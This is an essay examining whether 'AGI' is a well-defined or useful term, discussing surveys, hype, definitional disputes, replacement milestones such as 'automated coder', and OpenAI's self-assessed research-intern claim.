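The point about hype matters most here because it would apply even to a perfectly defined term. An investor who hears "AGI" may imagine a machine that cures every disease, even if the laboratory defines it as a score on ten tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but people misread technical terms in other fields too. For example, many readers imagine forests when astronomers call a planet "habitable", although astronomers use the word in an exact sense.

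Their alternative is weaker. If the field does want one overall goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is much vaguer than AGI. It doesn't exclude any research programme, since nearly everyone in AI, including people trying to build AGI, would claim to be doing it already. They answer that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers. That is true, but then those specific tests guide the work, not the overall goal, and defenders of AGI could say the same about their own tests.

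### A survey of 475 researchers

Salvaggio could cite evidence from the same month as his article that most AI researchers agreed with him. AAAI surveyed its community for its 2025 report and received 475 responses. Salvaggio reports that 77% of respondents would prioritise designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI". Van der Weij, summarising the report on LessWrong, writes that the other 23% would prioritise pursuing AGI.

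The wording makes the result hard to interpret. A researcher could prioritise acceptable risk over the direct pursuit of AGI and still want AGI, as long as it met that condition. The result also doesn't show that respondents find the term meaningless. In the same survey, 76% said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which they could hardly have judged without some idea of what AGI was.

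The survey also reflects academic opinion more than opinion at the laboratories that spend the most on AGI. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies, while about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 77% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

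### Marketing and "deep hype"

Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan", and other critics say the same about the term "AI". In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a mixture of unrelated technologies. A chatbot and a program that screens job applicants may have little in common, but when companies sell both as "AI", buyers may credit one with the successes of the other. Bender and Hanna recommend asking what a particular product automates, and they would call a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine".

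Their question is useful to anyone about to buy software. However, their own name for chatbots fails McDermott's test as badly as "UNDERSTAND" does, because it assumes that the program only produces text and understands nothing, which is one of the things in dispute. "G0034" carries no assumption either way. A word used for marketing can still describe something. "Waterproof" helps sell a coat, and a customer can check whether it's true by wearing the coat in the rain.

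Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how such a label attracts money for so long. Ordinary hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, and disappointment usually follows. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. A vague promise also attracts more kinds of backer, since each can imagine a different use for the technology, and promoters can change the plan or the name if one version disappoints. He contrasts this with insulin, which had one narrow purpose, so a failure would have been hard to explain away.

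This is a plausible account of how vagueness could help raise money, but Belsunces Gonçalves describes his paper as theoretical and draws on statements by people who promote AGI. Those statements are good evidence of what the promoters promised, but not of why investors believed them. Some may have invested simply because they saw customers paying for the products.

Better evidence about labels and money comes from the internet boom. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected, and those that did little business online gained about as much as the rest. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study for "AGI". The boom was also an unusual time, and people buying shares for a few days may be easier to impress than investors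 who can inspect a laboratory's work.

These promises are loose, but one with a date can still clearly fail if the machines fall far enough short. It is hard to judge only when they come close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". He didn't define work exactly, but by 1980 he was plainly wrong. In 2008 Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right is disputed, because today's systems meet some definitions and not others.

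### What a loose name is good for

"Artificial intelligence" was itself a loose label in a funding request, the 1955 application to the Rockefeller Foundation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the phrase appears there without fanfare, any description of human intelligence or any argument that machines could have it. Some participants at the Dartmouth workshop the following year preferred "complex information processing". Scientific American suggests that people might be slower to treat machines as human if AGI had a name like that. The founders disagreed about methods for decades, and the field produced much useful work without settling what intelligence is.

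The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer described in 1989 how people can cooperate without agreeing. They studied how a zoology museum in Berkeley worked in the early 20th century. Its director wanted evidence about how animals adapt to their surroundings, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted payment. All of them could use the same specimens and maps. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but definite enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

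"AGI" is flexible enough. An economist can use it for a machine that does most jobs and a psychologist for one with the full range of human abilities, and both can work on better memory for AI systems. It is less clear that the word is definite enough. At the museum, a collector could hand the director a trapped squirrel, and the director required a written record of where and when each animal was caught. The nearest equivalents in AI are shared programs, data and tests. Teams that disagree about AGI can still run their models on the same ARC-AGI games and compare the scores. These shared objects may do more to coordinate research than the word does, although a shared interest in AGI is one reason people built that test and use it.

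### Fusion had rival finishing lines too

Research on nuclear fusion shows that a project can have a famous name, large budgets and disputed milestones, and still have a goal. At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists fire lasers at a capsule of hydrogen fuel to make its atoms fuse. In an August 2021 shot, the lasers delivered about 1.9 megajoules and the fuel released about 1.4. Some physicists counted this as "ignition" because the fuel had heated itself faster than it lost heat, while others required the fuel to release more energy than the lasers delivered.

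In December 2022 a shot satisfied both definitions. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, so the gain was

3.15 / 2.05 ≈ 1.54

The facility, however, had drawn roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to fire the lasers. Measured against that, the result was

3.15 / 300 ≈ 0.01

Someone who cared about electricity supplies could say that the experiment had produced about 1% of the energy it used, a physicist could say that it had produced 154%, and both would be right. They could agree on every number and on what a later experiment would have to achieve, even if they argued about whether the shot deserved the headlines.

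Measurable thresholds didn't prevent hype about fusion. Many people who read that it had produced "more energy than it used" must have thought a power station was close. But they needed only one more number to correct that impression, whereas someone who hears that AGI has arrived may need to know the tasks, the standard of performance and the testing conditions to understand what has happened. Fusion researchers also had an agreed unit, the joule, while people comparing definitions of AGI have no equivalent.

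### New names in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have been changing their stated goals. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. That summer Meta gathered its AI teams into "Meta Superintelligence Labs", and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Amodei had already chosen the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI.

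Adding "personal" to "superintelligence" specifies who is supposed to benefit and who is supposed to be in charge. It doesn't affect how capable the system has to be, so Zuckerberg's goal is as clear or unclear as "superintelligence" was before. Suleyman changed more by describing systems that would stay within limits, serve people and tend to specialise in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis. An AI that diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor would be a definite and worthwhile goal, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if it did nothing else. The grand name seems to make Suleyman's goal harder to recognise.

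A change of name can reflect a real change in a project, even if it also helps the company escape a promise it couldn't keep. An October 2025 agreement with OpenAI had just allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, so Suleyman's announcement partly reflected a real change in what his division could do. A new team, budget or research plan would suggest that a new name marks a new project rather than relabeling the old one.

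Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called milestones such as AGI "kind of senseless", although he posted in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. He has little need to care about the name, because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft whichever kind of intelligence they say they are building.

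## Was "AGI" once a useful term, and can its claims be made without it?

Some people who now want to drop "AGI" think it used to be a good word. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared it with driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is all a driver needs to know for the first few hundred miles, but near the end she has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. An earlier LessWrong post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, uses a holiday in New York. Friends who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets. As the trip gets closer, they discover that one meant the state and another the city, and start arguing about Brooklyn or Broadway, which show to see and where to sit.

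### Seventeen years, from 1960 and from 2026

The choice of definition matters more as AGI gets closer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one system met the loosest definition of AGI in 2023 and another will meet the strictest in 2040. In 1960, AGI was 63 years away by the loosest definition and 80 years away by the strictest, and it is hard to think of a decision that would have depended on the difference. In 2026, AGI is three years in the past by the loosest definition and 14 years away by the strictest. A parent who asks what work will be left for her four-year-old will get very different advice from two experts who use different definitions, even if they agree about every machine and every date.

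The comparison with driving works only if all the possible destinations lie in the same direction. Some people in Florida call the region around Tampa "the Bay Area", so a driver leaving Los Angeles might need to ask which one the passengers meant. AI researchers had a similar problem with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort, but work on chess led to Deep Blue, which could only play chess. So even when they were far from building a machine as capable as a person, researchers couldn't rely on that goal to choose a direction.

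The term "AGI" worked better for a more limited purpose. When Goertzel and Pennachin adopted it, people could tell from the word "general" that someone wanted to build something other than spam filters and fraud detectors, without having to choose between the definitions.

### Uneven capabilities spread the definitions out

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas and argues that the best systems are now inside it. She doesn't think fuzziness is always a fault, since "love" and "justice" are fuzzy too. She attributes the term's problems more to how AI has developed than to the wording. If AI had progressed from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, systems might have met all the definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. Instead, AI's capabilities are uneven, so systems can meet some definitions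 long before others.

The definitions would cause less trouble if they were applied to people, because people who have one of the relevant abilities usually have the others. An adult who can do university mathematics can almost always remember what she did yesterday, so she would pass a test of either. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the ten-domain test but zero for storing long-term memories. The same definitions could have been harmless if AI had developed differently, and nobody who coined or adopted the term "AGI" could have known how much the definitions would diverge.

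Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was general in a way earlier systems weren't, but it was below human level in most respects. She notes that by early 2026, serious people had claimed in three different months that AGI had been achieved, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

She would keep "superintelligence" as a rough direction, because current systems are still far from anything the word describes. One of her readers doubts that this will last, since misleading definitions of ASI are already appearing. The reader has a point, because if a government calls a spam filter "super intelligence", the word becomes less useful as a direction even though no machine has improved.

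### Does disagreement show that AGI is near?

The New York post draws a further conclusion. Travellers argue about Broadway theatres when they are nearly there, so the fact that people argue about whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it is very close. A comment under the post turns this into a formula. If p is how likely someone thought it was that AGI had arrived before noticing the arguments, the new probability is

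P(AGI | arguments) = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − p) / p)

V = P(arguments | no AGI) / P(arguments | AGI)

V is the probability that people would argue if AGI had not arrived, divided by the probability that they would argue if it had. The comment assumes that V is small, meaning that people would be much less likely to argue if AGI had not arrived. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that AGI has arrived and sets V at 0.05 ends up at about 69%. With V at 0.8, the same person ends up at about 12%, and with V at 1 they stay at 10%.

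People might well have argued about AGI even if it were far off. Travellers discuss details because they know the date of their flight, but nobody knows the date of AGI. Hype, large investments and contracts that mention AGI could all start arguments about it. We also already knew that some people think AGI is near, and their disagreement with everyone else adds little to that. Another commenter pointed out that people disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which is no sign that it has begun. He also said that by "AGI" he meant AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star, so other people's arguments about chatbots give him no reason to expect such an AI soon.

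An ill-formed term would also produce arguments, so V would be close to 1, even though the formula would make no sense because p wouldn't be the probability of any event. You can tell an ill-formed term from a vague one by the pattern of the arguments. People who disagree at ten to twelve about whether it is "around noon" will agree by three in the afternoon that it isn't. At the North Pole, people could argue at any hour about whether it was noon, and waiting wouldn't settle the argument.

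"AGI" mostly fits the pattern of a vague term. It has clear cases on both sides, and arguments became common only when systems started to fall between them. Many people who deny that AGI has arrived can also name something missing, such as lasting memory. If they could say only that a system didn't feel like AGI yet, whatever it did, that would be better evidence that the term was ill-formed.

So the arguments suggest that AI has reached the near edge of Toner's cloud, but they don't show how far away the other edge is. In the invented example, it is 14 years away.

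### Moving the definition to the machine

A system can also seem to reach AGI because somebody has lowered the standard. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests that the easiest way might be "to redefine what the term means". In his example, a robot counts as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. Such a robot isn't very hard to build, and when somebody built one, news reports announced conclusive proof that robots were self-aware. Readers who didn't know the mirror definition took "self-aware" in its usual sense.

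Ng is right that a careful definition doesn't protect people who never see it. But he assumes, without a survey to support it, that most people already understand AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. That definition is also one of the stricter ones. Legg requires only the cognitive tasks that people typically do, and he isn't lowering anyone's standard by using that definition. A definition is more suspect when someone chooses it after seeing what their own system can do, and a company can avoid that suspicion by publishing its definition before it runs the tests.

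### Banning the word

The psychologist and philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James's friends argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), uses the story to introduce disputes that arise only because people disagree about the meaning of a word, and he proposes a way to detect them.

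1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is about more than the word. If there isn't, it is probably only about the word.

People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", since they agree on Pluto's size and orbit.

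Chalmers allows an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to express a real moral disagreement. He thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts. "AGI" isn't one of them, because people have explained it in other words ever since Gubrud first used it. Chalmers also recognises that some verbal disputes matter. A court can't ban a word in the contract it has to interpret, which is why the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI needed someone to give a verdict.

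Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a similar rule in 2008, named after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. He also used it to reveal disagreements that people don't know they have. Futurists who all say that AI will arrive within thirty years might find that they expect quite different things once they have to describe them without the term "AI". Yudkowsky warned against inventing a replacement for the banned word, and advised people to describe what they would observe.

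### "AGI by 2028 and ASI soon after"

Ana says, "We will have AGI by 2028 and ASI soon after", and Ben says we won't. If they ban both terms, they might discover that they hold the following views. The figures are invented.

| | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | By the end of 2028, one system will do 90 of 100 listed office jobs as well as the median worker | It will do 60 of them |
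| **Cost** | It will cost less than the workers' pay | The same, for the jobs it can do |
| **Reliability** | It will complete 99% of day-long assignments without a serious mistake | It will complete 90% |
| **Autonomy** | It will usually work for a month without help | Someone will have to step in most months |
| **Research speed** | By the end of 2030, AI developers will make five years' progress in one | They will make two years' progress in one |

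Ana and Ben agree about cost and disagree about everything else, so their original dispute wasn't only verbal. They can also see how their disagreements are connected. If mistakes are independent and the system can't correct them, the chance that it gets through 20 working days without a serious one is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82 for Ana

0.90^20 ≈ 0.12 for Ben

A gap of nine percentage points in reliability is enough to explain why they disagree so much about autonomy.

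Claims about which tasks AI can do can be badly misleading without a figure for reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software projects that would take a person years or even decades. These projects need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. At 90% reliability, the paper predicts a limit more like hours or days. The claim that AI can do a year's programming could therefore be true at 50% reliability but false at 90%.

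Cost should have its own row too, because an AI system that can do a job isn't always cheaper than a person. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher by use of AI agents was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.6 million over a year of 230 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

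The words "soon after" also need numbers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within a year of AI taking over a leading developer's coding, and a 60% chance within three years. He and his colleagues define ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional in a game were rated 2,400 and the best player 2,800, an ASI would need a rating of 3,600. This definition makes "much better" exact only in fields that have ratings.

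If Ana and Ben agreed on every row and still argued about whether to call the system an AGI, they would be arguing about a word. Ben might object instead that the system didn't really understand its work, which would be a new claim. They could then ban "understand" and try again.

Ana also meant that all these abilities would arrive together. She can say this without the banned word too, by predicting that the first system to do the 90 jobs will meet her other four expectations within a year. Toner's argument about uneven capabilities gives Ben a good reason to doubt that prediction.

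### Replacements with a definition attached

Five rows are too many for a headline or a conversation, so people have proposed shorter replacements. AISafety.info, an introductory website about the risks of AI, defines "transformative AI" as any AI powerful enough to transform society. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker who popularised the term, sets a much higher standard: AI with at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Outsiders could check this without access to a laboratory, but only afterwards, and historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began. Toner adds that an enormous change might not show up in economic statistics, and suggests looking at measures such as energy use. The term could easily drift between these two standards, because smartphones arguably transformed society but had far less impact than the invention of farming.

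Karnofsky's other term is PASTA, which stands for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He argues that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive change, whether or not it counted as AGI. This identifies the ability that matters and explains why. But "automating" is vague, since computers have automated parts of science for decades. To judge whether a system qualified, an outsider would need to know how much of the work people still did. The odd name may help keep the meaning stable, because few companies will want to use it in their advertising.

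Amodei's "powerful AI" has the opposite problem. His October 2024 essay describes it in some detail, but the name conveys none of that detail, and any company can truthfully call its latest model powerful. The system he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can spend days or weeks on a task by itself. Its owner can also run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Outsiders with access could test how long it works alone and how fast, but they would find it harder to decide whether it was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

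The AI Futures Project uses a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". In December 2025 it described this as an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters seem to have meant the same thing both times, but an AI could meet the later description without meeting the earlier one. A company might produce 100 units of software with engineers and AI together, 40 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but it would lose 60% of its output without them, so the AI hasn't replaced them in the ordinary sense.

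Outsiders can't easily check the later description either, because no company is likely to try both options to see which is worse. The milestone is still much more definite than "AGI", and the forecasters really do disagree about when it will be reached. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median date was mid-2032 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029, though they used the same definition and model. The AI Futures Project attributes part of the difference to their intuitions about how quickly coding agents will improve. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

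### An intern assessed by its employer

OpenAI chose a milestone that sounds even more modest. In October 2025 Altman said the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal.

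The description of the intern had changed a little between March and September. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" system that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. In the September announcement, the intern carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". The length of the tasks stayed the same. In the March interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already spoken of work that would take a person a few days (quoted in Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*).

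This doesn't clearly prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, since "by itself" was Heaven's phrase and human interns also work under direction. But the choice of wording affects whether the system meets the standard. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can work under human direction, but it could hardly do most of those tasks by itself.

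OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. The announcement doesn't specify a success rate that an intern has to reach.

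Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Its conclusion may still be correct, and the company disclosed figures that critics can use against it. OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028. A claim to have done so would be much easier to check if the company published the pass mark in advance and let outside scientists choose and grade some of the tasks. Otherwise, as happened with "AGI", the meaning of "automated researcher" could drift, from a system that needs occasional advice to one that needs none.

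The announcement also relies heavily on "RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Willison commented, "I think it's their new AGI." The term already covers a wide range, from researchers using a model to write code for its successor to a system that develops its successors without people. OpenAI therefore has to write "full RSI" when it means the latter, which it says it doesn't yet know how to reach safely. It is more useful to drop the abbreviation and ask what people still do. By OpenAI's own account, its people in September 2026 set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.
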